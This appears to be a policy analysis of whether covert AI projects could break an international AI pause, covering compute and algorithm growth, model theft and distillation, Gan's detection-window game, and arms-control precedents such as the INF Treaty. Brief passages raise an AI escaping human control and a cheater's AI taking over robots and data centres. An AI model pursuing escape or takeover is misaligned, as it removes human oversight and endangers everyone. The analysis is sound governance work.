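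Better algorithms can explain most of the recent progress while chips remain scarce and important, because researchers need chips to find the algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds a model on this idea. It measures an AI system by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system can complete at a given reliability. Both time horizons and computing power grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper shows that if spending on compute also produces better algorithms, growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. Under OpenAI's projection of its future compute, AI would reach month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the past trend suggests.

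Taken literally, this model implies that a cheater's progress would eventually stop, because a hidden stock of chips doesn't grow. But the model excludes by assumption the case that would help a cheater most, in which AI systems improve their own software fast enough to keep progressing without more chips. And because computing power and capability rose together throughout the period, the record can't show what would have happened if only one had grown.

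Evidence about individual discoveries is mixed too. Most of the advances in the early study that MIRI cites needed very few chips. One of Plan A's readers estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. These could both be right if a few discoveries that need many chips produce most of the gain. The AI Futures Project lists this as an open question and would like to know how to encourage methods that work only at large scale, since a small hidden project could not use them.

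### How fast methods improve

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. To get this estimate, Epoch AI's researchers put models on a common scale of capability, compared each model's score with the compute used to train it, and worked out statistically how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from software. On this scale, frontier models improve each year by about as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5.

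At the sixfold rate, a model that would take the example's 10,000-chip site 290 days to train now would take 48 days after one year of progress and eight days after two. Epoch AI points out that a developer can also use a more efficient method to achieve more with the same compute, so the site could instead train a better model in the original 290 days.

The hidden project would be unlikely to produce a sixfold gain every year by itself, because the estimate describes years when thousands of researchers at well-equipped companies were looking for better methods. Few people outside the project would be looking under a real halt. If the agreement capped compute but left research free, the search would continue and the cheater could read the results.

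Faster software progress also affects the factor of six, because it suggests that ideas run out more slowly, which means a smaller b in the formula. With a still at 0.6 and b at zero, a tenfold cut slows takeoff by a factor of 4 and a 200-fold cut by a factor of 24. The evidence from Kaplan and from Ho and colleagues is therefore a reason to plan for the lower part of the range, but a project that needs 24 years to do one year's work is still slow. For it to go much faster, a would also have to be lower, meaning that researchers could do well with very few experiments.

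All of this assumes AI continues to work roughly as it does now. A reader of the AI Futures Project's follow-up post puts the computing power of a human brain at 10^15 operations a second, about what one H100 performs. If somebody learned to build AI as efficient as a brain, 500,000 hidden chips could run 500,000 human-level minds. Nobody knows how to do that, and nobody can usefully estimate from past trends how likely a small team is to find out.

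### Methods that leak

A hidden project can use discoveries made elsewhere. Researchers publish, talk to friends and change jobs, and a rival's spies may be able to copy unpublished work.

Plan A prefers adding chips to improving methods, to limit how much a cheater gains from leaked methods. Suppose the legal projects become a thousand times stronger, measured by their chips multiplied by the efficiency of their software, and every method leaks. If a factor of 100 comes from chips and 10 from methods, the hidden project becomes only ten times stronger, and the legal projects' advantage grows from 200-fold to 20,000-fold. If the whole gain comes from methods, the legal projects' advantage stays at 200-fold, and the hidden project also becomes a thousand times stronger, which brings it much closer to whatever level is dangerous.

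Plan A tries to slow the development of new methods by making companies publish them, on the theory that a company won't spend much on discoveries its competitors can use at once. Some readers doubt this, because whoever finds a method first still has a head start, and because researchers like to publish, so openness might attract good people to the field. One reader reports that a member of Plan A's team accepted much of this criticism on a podcast and said that regulation would have to provide most of the restraint.

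Another reader thinks regulation would fail through ordinary bureaucracy, and gives an invented but believable example. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that makes its model smoother to use. Some academics suspect that the data has also made the model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, Europeans and two American companies have probably copied the method. Nothing terrible has happened, so everyone lets it pass. The reader doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half this way.

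As an alternative, a third reader would restrict the sharing of AI methods by law, as the United States has done with military radar and nuclear research. Chinese officials would be stationed in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. The restrictions would keep dangerous methods away from most of the world. But another reader replied that both governments would learn about any breakthrough, and each could then run it in secret. Secrecy laws are more effective against small groups than against the two states most able to cheat.

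### Models that somebody steals

Stealing a finished model saves even more computing than copying a method. The thief gets the result of all the experiments and the final training run, and needs only enough chips to run the model. If the model can do AI research, the hidden project can also use it to do work that would otherwise require human researchers, who might defect.

China's incentive to steal American AI is growing. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China had limited reasons to do so until recently, but the best models now give an advantage in hacking. Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available when he testified in April, so China could learn the model's capabilities only by stealing it. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found. Lohn expects thieves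 to be interested in algorithms, chips and practical knowledge of how to train models, as well as the models.

Plan A would keep models in data centres with outside connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. Guards would also search people for storage devices. In the scenario, the two governments resume progress in January 2030, once they are satisfied with these defences. The AI Futures Project says they should stay paused for longer if they are not satisfied.

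Slow connections cannot prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Under Plan A, people all over the world are meant to have access to the AI systems, so the connections have to carry answers to them. A cheater could pose as thousands of ordinary customers and collect those answers. The AI Futures Project still wants better ways to limit how much capability a cheater could gain this way.

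A cheater that steals a model catches up to where the model's owner was on the day of the theft. Under a halt the owner stays there, so one theft is enough for the cheater to start even with the honest side. If the best legal models keep improving, the cheater has to keep stealing or it will fall behind again.

### A moving frontier or a full halt

The speed of the legal projects therefore matters as much as the speed of the hidden one. Suppose both start level, and measure progress in years at the speed of an unrestrained race. If the hidden project moves at speed c and the legal projects at speed l, the cheater's lead after t years is

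(c − l) × t.

Under a full halt, l is zero, so any progress gives the cheater a lead. The table compares the results of ten years of cheating under a halt and under an agreement in which legal AI advances at a quarter of racing speed.

| Hidden project's speed | Full halt | Legal frontier at quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixtieth | Cheater leads by 2 months | Cheater is 28 months behind |
| One-tenth | Cheater leads by 1 year | Cheater is 18 months behind |
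| One-half | Cheater leads by 5 years | Cheater leads by 2.5 years |

A moving frontier protects the honest side very well if hidden projects are slow. But if hidden projects can run at half speed, a frontier that moves at quarter speed only reduces the cheater's lead. A moving frontier also gives honest researchers better systems for studying safety and finding cheaters.

But a cheater's AI can be dangerous however far ahead the honest state is. Under Plan A, permitted research keeps producing methods and models that a cheater might take, and by the mid-2030s the best permitted AI systems are about as good as top human experts. A cheater that stole one then would have much less left to do than one that stole a 2026 model. Keeping the honest state ahead also wouldn't prevent an AI from escaping human control, which is what Scher and colleagues fear most.

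The difference between the two designs also shrinks over time. When Plan A's frontier stops in the mid-2030s, its l becomes zero too, and the hidden project starts to catch up. On the dates the reader inferred from the scenario, the hidden project would reach the legal ceiling around 2043, after the legal projects had moved beyond it. If solving the safety problems took ten years longer than planned, the hidden project could pass the ceiling while everyone else was still below it.

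### Would it be better to dismantle chip production?

Some of Plan A's readers would go much further than stopping frontier AI development. One proposes that the United States, its allies and China destroy a large share of their AI chips, the factories that make them, the lithography machines inside those factories and the equipment for building such machines. They would also break up the teams who know how to build them. The reader estimates that the world would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, which would give governments time to repair a failed agreement.

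Another reader's account of China's lithography programme gives some support to that estimate. China began trying to build its own machine for the finest circuits in about 2019. By 2025 it had a prototype, but the prototype had made no working chips, and the government's target for those was 2028. Meeting that target would take China about nine years in total, even with plenty of money and help from former ASML employees who had done the work before.

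Plan A replied that dismantling might well be as good as its own proposal or better, but that the main worry was covert projects. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage, since legal AI would be far ahead of it. If the rest of the world had given up advanced chips, the same project might become very important. Plan A describes a scenario in which the project improves its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold between 2030 and 2040 while diplomats argue about how to restart AI research safely. It could then be a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence might follow a few years later.

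The reader gave several reasons to be less afraid of this:

- Governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries would probably not want to build superintelligence in secret.
- Spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of exposing a covert project, and other states would then very likely bomb it.
- Chips may mostly fail after about five years of use, and the cheater could not buy new ones.
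- A clever AI would still need robots and factories to become a military power. It would have to build them in a world that had few, where others would see them going up.

The last of these also counts against Plan A, which fills the world with data centres, robots and drones. A cheater with a smarter AI than anyone else's could try to take over some of this equipment instead of building its own.

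A third participant rejected the first argument, saying that each government could still gain power by building AI slightly better than the agreement allowed, however frightened they both were. Greater fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but they would then cheat on that limit. The reader answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it.

The rate at which chips fail might settle much of the dispute if anyone could measure it. In the paper's example, the project runs on the same chips for ten years. If most of them fail after five, the project has to run them gently, hide a large reserve of spares or finish early. But the reader was unsure of the five-year figure.

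The argument about robots is strong if the cheater wants to fight a conventional war, but weaker if it wants to break into other countries' computers, because software can do that without new factories. Dismantling chip production would leave a cheater with less to steal or take over, but it would also leave the honest side with weaker AI to defend itself.

The paper also considers plausible a middle course in which governments heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. One supporter thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. It avoids the difficult job of policing ideas, but anyone with hidden chips could also use those ideas.

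### A project that imitates the cheater

Honest governments could keep track of what a hidden project might achieve during a halt by running a supervised project of their own. An international authority would give a team as many chips as it thought a cheater might have hidden, and see how far the team got. Inspectors would learn roughly how capable a hidden project might be after two years or five, and what sort of traces it would leave. If the team made surprisingly fast progress with 50,000 chips, governments would know to search for smaller sites.

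MIRI has mixed feelings about having a supervised team test how far a secret project could get. Sometimes it sees the idea as an ordinary security test, like a company paying people to break into its own systems. At other times it sees the idea as asking the good side to "chase a ghost off of a cliff", because the team would be building what the agreement exists to prevent. MIRI argues that if an international authority could develop such AI safely, the world wouldn't need a halt and could let everyone continue under the same supervision. But it also dislikes the thought of governments knowing less and less about a possible rival as the agreement goes on for decades. It takes no firm position and would leave the decision to the negotiators.

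The results would also be less certain than they seemed, because the authority would have to guess how many chips the cheater had, and one team might get lucky or miss an idea that another would find. A real covert project would probably also try to steal the team's discoveries.

The authority could reduce the danger by stopping the team at a fixed level and estimating how much further it could have gone, or by testing only whether the team could find more efficient ways to train models that already exist. The experiment would be much safer under Plan A, because a team with so few chips should stay well behind the legal frontier and produce nothing that governments did not already have. Under a halt, the team would soon have the most capable AI in the world, unless a real cheater was ahead of it.

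## How much time a halted state has to respond

Even a slow hidden project will eventually overtake a state that has halted AI development. If the honest state was ahead when the agreement began, it has until it is overtaken to find the violation and restart its own programme. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how much time that gives the state and how this changes during a pause.

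In the main example, a leading country and a country six months behind it agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months, and the follower secretly carries on. The leader is still ahead when it restarts if

min(D + r, remaining pause) < T,

where D is the detection lag, r is the response delay and T is the overtaking time. The remaining pause matters because the leader will restart when the agreement ends, whether or not it has found anything. If the pause has three months left, even perfectly hidden cheating gets only a three-month run. Earlier in the pause, inspectors have to find the violation within T − r months, which is the response window.

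### A leader, a follower and growing compute

The model begins at a milestone called the Automated Coder, when AI can take over the engineering work of building AI. It ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 between these two points.

Compute doubles every six months, whatever the countries do with it. After t months it is

K(t) = K(0) × 2^(t/6).

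Each country divides its compute between serving customers, safety research and capability research. If a share x goes to capability research, the leader's capability rises at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5.

The exponent of 0.5 means that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. φ(F) is the productivity of research when models of capability F help with it. It rises tenfold between the two milestones, so progress accelerates. A leader at full speed, with half its compute on capability research, takes about 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish.

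The follower's capability, B, rises at the speed

dB/dt = a × 2^(t/12) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − B).

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research, which doubles in speed every twelve months rather than every six, again because of the exponent. The rest is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. Diffusion stops when the follower catches up, because it then has nothing left to copy from the leader.

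### Why a six-month gap takes twelve months to close

Before the halt, the follower was six months behind the leader and advancing at the same pace. If it kept up that pace, it would catch up six months after the leader stopped. But most of its speed came from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes.

If the follower's own research has a constant speed a, and the gap at the halt is G, the overtaking time is

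T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a.

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. When u is 3.9, the follower takes twelve months to close a six-month gap. It closes 41 percent of the gap in the first three months, 28 percent in the next three, 19 percent in the three after that and 12 percent in the last three.

The twelve months are an input to the model, taken from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. That paper puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models and using American algorithms. Both figures are judgements. Gan took a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, and solved for the amount of diffusion that would produce both. In the full model,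 where research accelerates, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress and close 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

That share is sensitive to the size of the lead. The simple formula gives 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month one. Scher and colleagues thought that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a halted United States in about six months. If the lead is also six months, their estimate leaves no room for diffusion.

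A leader that slows down without stopping is much harder to overtake. In the calibrated model, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability. The leader can match that by spending just under 1 percent of its compute on capability research, because research speed varies with the square root of compute and so falls by less than compute does. It would stay ahead, which it could not do under a full halt, but it would have almost no time to respond if the follower sped up.

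### The time shrinks while both sides comply

While both countries keep the agreement, they accumulate chips, but the gap between their models stays the same. A follower that starts cheating after one year has four times its initial compute and does its own research twice as fast. After two years, it has sixteen times its initial compute and does research four times as fast. Diffusion does not speed up, because the gap has not changed. The overtaking time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

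The table adds the three-month response delay from the first example and the two monthly chances of detection suggested earlier, 10 percent for a large hidden project and 2 percent for a small one.

| Cheating begins in month | Overtaking time | Response window | Found in time at 10% a month | Found in time at 2% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 9.0 months | 61% | 17% |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 7.3 months | 53% | 14% |
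| 12 | 8.6 months | 5.6 months | 45% | 11% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 4.1 months | 35% | 8% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 2.7 months | 25% | 5% |

A fixed standard for inspectors can therefore work at first and fail later. Suppose negotiators require inspectors to find any violation within a year. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 of a 24-month pause and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard but are more than a month too late. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or scheduling the restart earlier.

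Comparing the two countries' best permitted models would give no warning of this.

### What monitoring has to achieve and what it can cost

Having enough time to respond does not mean that both governments will want the agreement. Gan examines this with a game in which the leader proposes a level of monitoring, the follower accepts or refuses, and each then decides whether to cheat. The four possible outcomes have these values for each country:

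| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other side does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side advances | 0.6 |

The values assume that survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4, split equally between the countries unless one breaks away and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if only one does and 40 percent if neither does. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Pausing together is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and cheating successfully is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

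Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does, so they end up in a race that both like less than a pause. Monitoring helps because a cheater caught in time gets only the value of a race. If q is the chance of being caught within the response window, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. Once q reaches 32 percent, cheating is no better than cooperating.

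Let m be the rate at which inspectors would find a violation, in findings per month. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w.

With a twelve-month window, the required detection rate is 3.2 percent a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a project, and a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. This is still enough in the model because it makes cheating no better than complying on average. A government worried about a rival that miscalculates or likes to gamble would want a higher detection rate.

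A halted state may not be willing to pay for more monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Monitoring at level m is assumed to cost each country 27m, so m cannot exceed 1.5 / 27 = 0.056. Even a 50 percent chance of catching a cheater within a year would cost each country slightly more than 1.5.

Monitoring can satisfy both conditions only if the response window is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.9 months. In the main example, the leader restarts as soon as it has evidence, so the response delay is zero and the window equals the overtaking time. The overtaking time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, any monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

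The agreement is possible up to month 18.9, but it is not guaranteed. If each government expects the other to race, racing is still its best response.

### What would move the date

Other assumptions lead to different dates.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Response delay of one month | 14.8 |
| Response delay of two months | 10.9 |
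| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Each month a government delays its response shortens the agreement's life by about four months. A delay of more than about five months would rule out the agreement from the start, because the initial twelve months would be cut to less than the 6.9 needed for deterrence.

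With monitoring at half the cost, the response window only has to be 3.4 months. In that case, the end of the pause sets the limit. A follower that started cheating in month 31.8 would need 4.2 months to overtake the leader, and the pause would have 4.2 months left. A follower that started later would not overtake before the leader restarted.

Matched safety research raises the value of cooperating without changing how quickly the follower could overtake the leader. The follower's safety programme normally learns half as fast as the leader's. If the agreement makes it learn equally fast, the simulated chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause drops from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. Cutting the game's assumed 10 percent chance of catastrophe by the same proportion raises the value of pausing together from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then a little less tempted to cheat and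 monitoring is worth a little more, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

### When the two countries are closer together

A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute would need only 4.4 months to overtake it at the start of a pause, because the leader covered the same ground earlier with fewer chips. After two years of accumulating chips, the follower would need 1.2 months. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either side would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

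This is awkward for Plan A, which would make the countries more alike. Tom Davidson of Forethought points out that China would nearly catch up in compute and gain free access to the best algorithms.

If the two countries start with equally good AI, a cheater is ahead from the first day, so the overtaking time is zero. Gan then calculates how long cooperation can last depending on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes twelve months of full-speed progress, cooperation is possible until month 12.4. If it takes the whole 18-month development, cooperation is possible until month 22.8. If six months is enough, an agreement cannot start.

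The leader may also cheat, and the follower would then need time to respond. The main example fixes that time at twelve months, so both sides start with twelve months. After that, the leader's shrinking time to respond to a cheating follower sets the limit. But the leader's chips accumulate too. If a leader's breakout becomes decisive after twelve months of full-speed progress, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster, and the limit is reached at month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

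### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control, and fairly small changes to such inputs affect the result. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control after a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the last possible month would be 10.8. At 60 percent, it would be 2.9.

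The risks of catastrophe in the game are also lower than in the simulation it accompanies, where a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At 80 percent, the leader would at first rather let a cheater get ahead than restart and join the race. Its threat to respond becomes believable only in month 6.1, after safety research has made a race more survivable, and cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. If a race has only a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable at once, but the agreement is worth so little that cooperation is possible for only about three days.

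The benefit of pausing depends on what happens when one country finishes. The simulation usually assumes that the first to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause that both sides keep lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent. If the slower country instead keeps going after the other finishes, the same pause lowers it only from 99 to 79 percent.

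The model also counts being overtaken as losing, although in its own simulation the leader can be overtaken and still finish first. If the follower cheats from the beginning and the leader stays halted for all 36 months, the follower passes it. But the leader then restarts with 64 times its original compute and completes 18 months of development in 3.6 months, while the follower has nobody left to copy and progresses slowly through its own research. Month 18.9 therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because the cheater can use it before the leader restarts.

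The least realistic assumption is that the follower secretly runs its entire normal programme, with all its chips and researchers, new chips arriving on schedule and the same access to the leader's methods as before. If that follower were China, it would have to hide the work of roughly a million chips, most of them in buildings that inspectors know about. Cheating on that scale would look more like an open breakout, and inspectors should notice it long before twelve months were up. A project that could stay hidden would be much smaller, and therefore slower.

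### Months or decades

Gan's estimate is in months and Plan A's is more than a decade, mainly because the cheaters differ in size. The share of its chips that the follower hides connects the two estimates.

Let s be the share of the follower's chips in the hidden project. Under the model's square-root rule, the project's own research runs at √s times the speed of the full programme. If copying continues as before, the overtaking time becomes

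T = ln(1 + u/√s) / δ.

If the project can copy nothing more, it has to close the whole gap through its own research, which takes a time of G / (a√s). The last two rows of the table use the high and low ends of the AI Futures Project's range for how much China could divert, about a quarter and about a fiftieth of its present stock.

| Chips in the secret project | Overtaking time if copying continues | Overtaking time without copying |
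|---|---|---|
| All of them | 12 months | 2.5 years |
| A quarter | 16 months | 5 years |
| One in fifty | 25 months | 17 years |

These figures are rough because the simple formula doesn't account for better models speeding up research. It also leaves out growth in the number of chips, which is reasonable for a project that cannot buy any.

Having few chips slows the cheater far more when it cannot copy. A project with a fiftieth of the chips still overtakes in about two years if copying continues at the full rate. That is probably an underestimate, because the model's diffusion term lets a project copy without using any chips. In practice, a small team would need chips to distil an AI model or to test a method it had copied. It could avoid most of that work by stealing a finished AI model, in which case two years might be an overestimate.

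Plan A's hidden project also has much more work to do. A follower in Gan's model only has to close a six-month gap, while Plan A's estimate of more than a decade covers an entire intelligence explosion. By the model's research equation, closing the gap takes about 5 months of work at the leader's speed on the day of the halt, and the whole intelligence explosion takes about 32 months. Plan A's estimate is based on a case with 3 million hidden chips and 100 million doing legal research. With 3 percent of the compute, the hidden project works at 17 percent of the speed and needs about 15 years.

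The two models largely agree when they assume the cheater has the same chips and the same amount of progress to make. Small projects lose somewhat less speed in Gan's model, where a tenfold cut in chips slows research about threefold, compared with five- or sixfold in the AI Futures Project's estimates. Both answers might hold for a single hidden project, which could catch up with a halted leader within a year or two by copying it, and then need a decade or more to get far beyond it.

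The starting date also matters. Gan's agreement begins at the Automated Coder milestone, while Plan A's scenario begins a year before it. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reply defending the plan says that covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement began at that milestone or later. By then a cheater would have models that could do much of its research.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of the scenario, expresses more doubt that small projects are harmless. It considers the plan's guesses about a covert project's compute needs plausible but uncertain, and supports publishing all research only if governments can suppress such projects.

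### Building in more time

Negotiators could first choose how much time they need and then work out what to restrict. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay, proposes this for an AI pause, modelled on the one-year target in the Iran deal. It would limit AI to a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The target is that long because the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and slow institutions need at least a year to react.

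The essay's target is breakout time, meaning the time needed to reach a dangerous capability rather than the leader's level, but the same restrictions affect both. A pause that allowed better models could compensate by allowing fewer chips. If somebody leaked a more efficient method, the authority in charge could lower the permitted level and order the destruction of the best models. The essay proposes starting with the destruction of GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models, because it predicts that AI will be able to improve itself without human help within one to two years at the current pace. This would gain less time than it seems to, because nobody can recall models that anyone can download, and by the essay's own figures those are only six to eight months behind.

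Gan's results suggest that such a limit would have to fall over time even if nothing leaked, as long as factories kept producing chips. In the model, the overtaking time shrinks only because compute grows, so it would stay constant if the stock of chips stopped growing. It would also be somewhat longer than twelve months, because that figure assumes the follower keeps adding chips while it catches up.

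Davidson's proposal to freeze hardware and let software advance slowly would have this effect. He adds that a hardware freeze is easier to reverse, because governments could build more data centres later if they needed them but would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy chips that had already accumulated. *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that extra chips are so dangerous, because an intelligence explosion need not run at full speed and people may understand better by then how to keep AI under control. That hope is reasonable if the explosion happens openly, but a cheater that expected inspectors to catch it would have good reason to hurry.

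Governments could also slow the follower before the agreement starts. In the model, halving diffusion through better security lengthens the overtaking time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research by a quarter, for instance with export controls on chips, lengthens it to 13.5 months. A leader that took three months to respond would use up all the time gained from either measure.

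## What happens after a violation is discovered

A state that discovers a hidden AI project gains nothing until it acts on the discovery. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the general point in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). Officials were then arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, and he thought they were neglecting what would happen next. A state that expects to be caught may cheat anyway if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. His earlier RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), held that the risk of detection deters a state only if the state fears consequences that outweigh its gains from cheating.

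### Why restoring the balance may not deter

Iklé distinguished between restorative and punitive responses, as Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Restorative measures return the military balance to where it stood before the agreement. Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than before, for example by starting a long military build-up against it. Iklé expected little from restoration alone, because the cheater would either gain or end up where it started.

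Suppose a cheater gains g if nobody stops it, and the other side has a chance p of responding in time. If the response only restores the balance, cheating is worth (1 − p) × g on average, which is above zero unless a timely response is certain. To deter the cheater, the response has to impose a further loss L, large enough that

p × L > (1 − p) × g.

If the chance of a timely response is 50 percent, the loss has to exceed the gain. If it is 10 percent, the loss has to exceed nine times the gain.

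An AI agreement might be easier to protect than this suggests. If both states prefer a pause to a race, the cheater loses something it values when the pause collapses, even if nobody punishes it. That is why a 32 percent chance of a timely response was enough in Gan's game. But if a state signed only to slow its rival down, as Dodge and Hochberg suspect China would, it loses little when the agreement ends, and Iklé's arithmetic applies.

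Iklé doubted that governments would impose the extra loss. He expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and thought the injured government might not want to endanger its other policies over a violation that had already happened. World opinion would not help for long, because "memory is so short". To punish the violator, the injured country would also have to make what he called a double sacrifice, spending more on defence and accepting a greater risk of an arms race.

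He also thought the public would have to see the evidence as authoritative and impartial. Roberts found that American evidence often fell short. The United States could not persuade its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, or persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it bombed in Sudan had made weapons. Roberts adds that other governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. A claim that a particular warehouse holds 50,000 chips being used to train a forbidden model would invite similar disputes.

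### Eleven years over one missile

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Russia later broke it with a cruise missile called the 9M729. The dates in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

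| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins secret development |
| Late 2000s | Russia begins flight tests |
| 2008 | American agencies notice suspicious activity |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration starts telling members of Congress |
| 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently begins deployment |
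| December 2017 | The United States announces economic measures and research on a missile of its own |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will withdraw |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States suspends the treaty and gives six months' notice |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

Russia disguised its tests of the 9M729 missile by splitting them into two kinds that could each pass as legal. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia flew the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. An AI laboratory could split up a violation in a similar way, by trying a forbidden method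 in runs too small to need approval and practising large-scale training with approved methods.

American analysts took about six years to reach a formal finding that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggests that they may have disagreed about the missile's range, or that Russia may not have tested it beyond 500 km until 2012 or 2013. The Arms Control Association reported that early in 2014 a State Department spokeswoman still described the matter as under "an ongoing review".

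The United States also had trouble using what it knew. When it publicly accused Russia in 2014, it gave no evidence and no details of the missile. Russia denied everything and kept asking for more information. American officials thought Russia was trying to learn how they had detected the tests. When the United States published the missile's Russian name in late 2017, Russia admitted that the missile existed but said its range was legal. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile. The United States refused because a static display could not show how far the missile could fly, and demanded that Russia destroy it.

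In the INF case, the detection lag was about six years, from the first flight tests to the public finding. The response delay was another four and a half years, until the United States suspended the treaty. In Gan's main example, a secret follower overtakes a halted leader in twelve months. To respond in time, a government that needed four and a half years would have to discover the violation three and a half years before it began. But the INF timetable would be fast enough against a very slow project. In the same model, a follower with a fiftieth of the chips and nothing to copy would take about 17 years to overtake the leader.

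Governments might well respond faster to a violation of an AI agreement. In early 2017 James Mattis, the nominee for US defence secretary, wrote before his Senate hearing that Russia's missile violation would not give it a "significant military advantage". On that view, Washington could wait. Officials who believed that a rival was months from superintelligence would feel more pressure to act. They might also have weaker evidence than in the missile case, because radar can track a missile test.

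In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018), Koch, Scheber and Guthe examined other violations: German rearmament after Versailles, a forbidden Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's weapons programmes and North Korea's nuclear programme. Diplomacy resolved only the Soviet violation, after the United States had pressed its demand for more than six years, and a change of leadership in Moscow probably helped. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that they chose only cases of cheating, so we cannot infer from their study how often the prospect of a response deters governments from cheating.

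*The Cost of Being Cheated Under an Agreement to Restrain AI* attributes the outcomes of past violations mostly to which side cared more. In three of the cases, the violator had much more at stake than the states enforcing the rules. In the Soviet case, the two sides started with similar resolve, and the American side kept it longer. The parties to an AI agreement could also start with similar resolve, because each government might think its survival was at risk.

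### Possible responses and how quickly they work

The honest state could restart its own programme, pressure the cheater or try to stop the project directly. The times below are rough judgements, apart from the inspection deadlines, which come from the MIRI draft.

| Response | Time to begin | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart development | Days | Weeks to months | Brings back the race |
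| Economic sanctions | Weeks | Months to years | The cheater may accept the cost |
| Chip denial | Days to weeks | Years | Does not touch chips the cheater already has |
| Inspection | About a week | Days after access | The accused may refuse |
| Cyber sabotage | Days if prepared, otherwise months | Hours to months | Needs a way into the project |
| Military attack | Hours to days | The same day | Needs a location and risks war |

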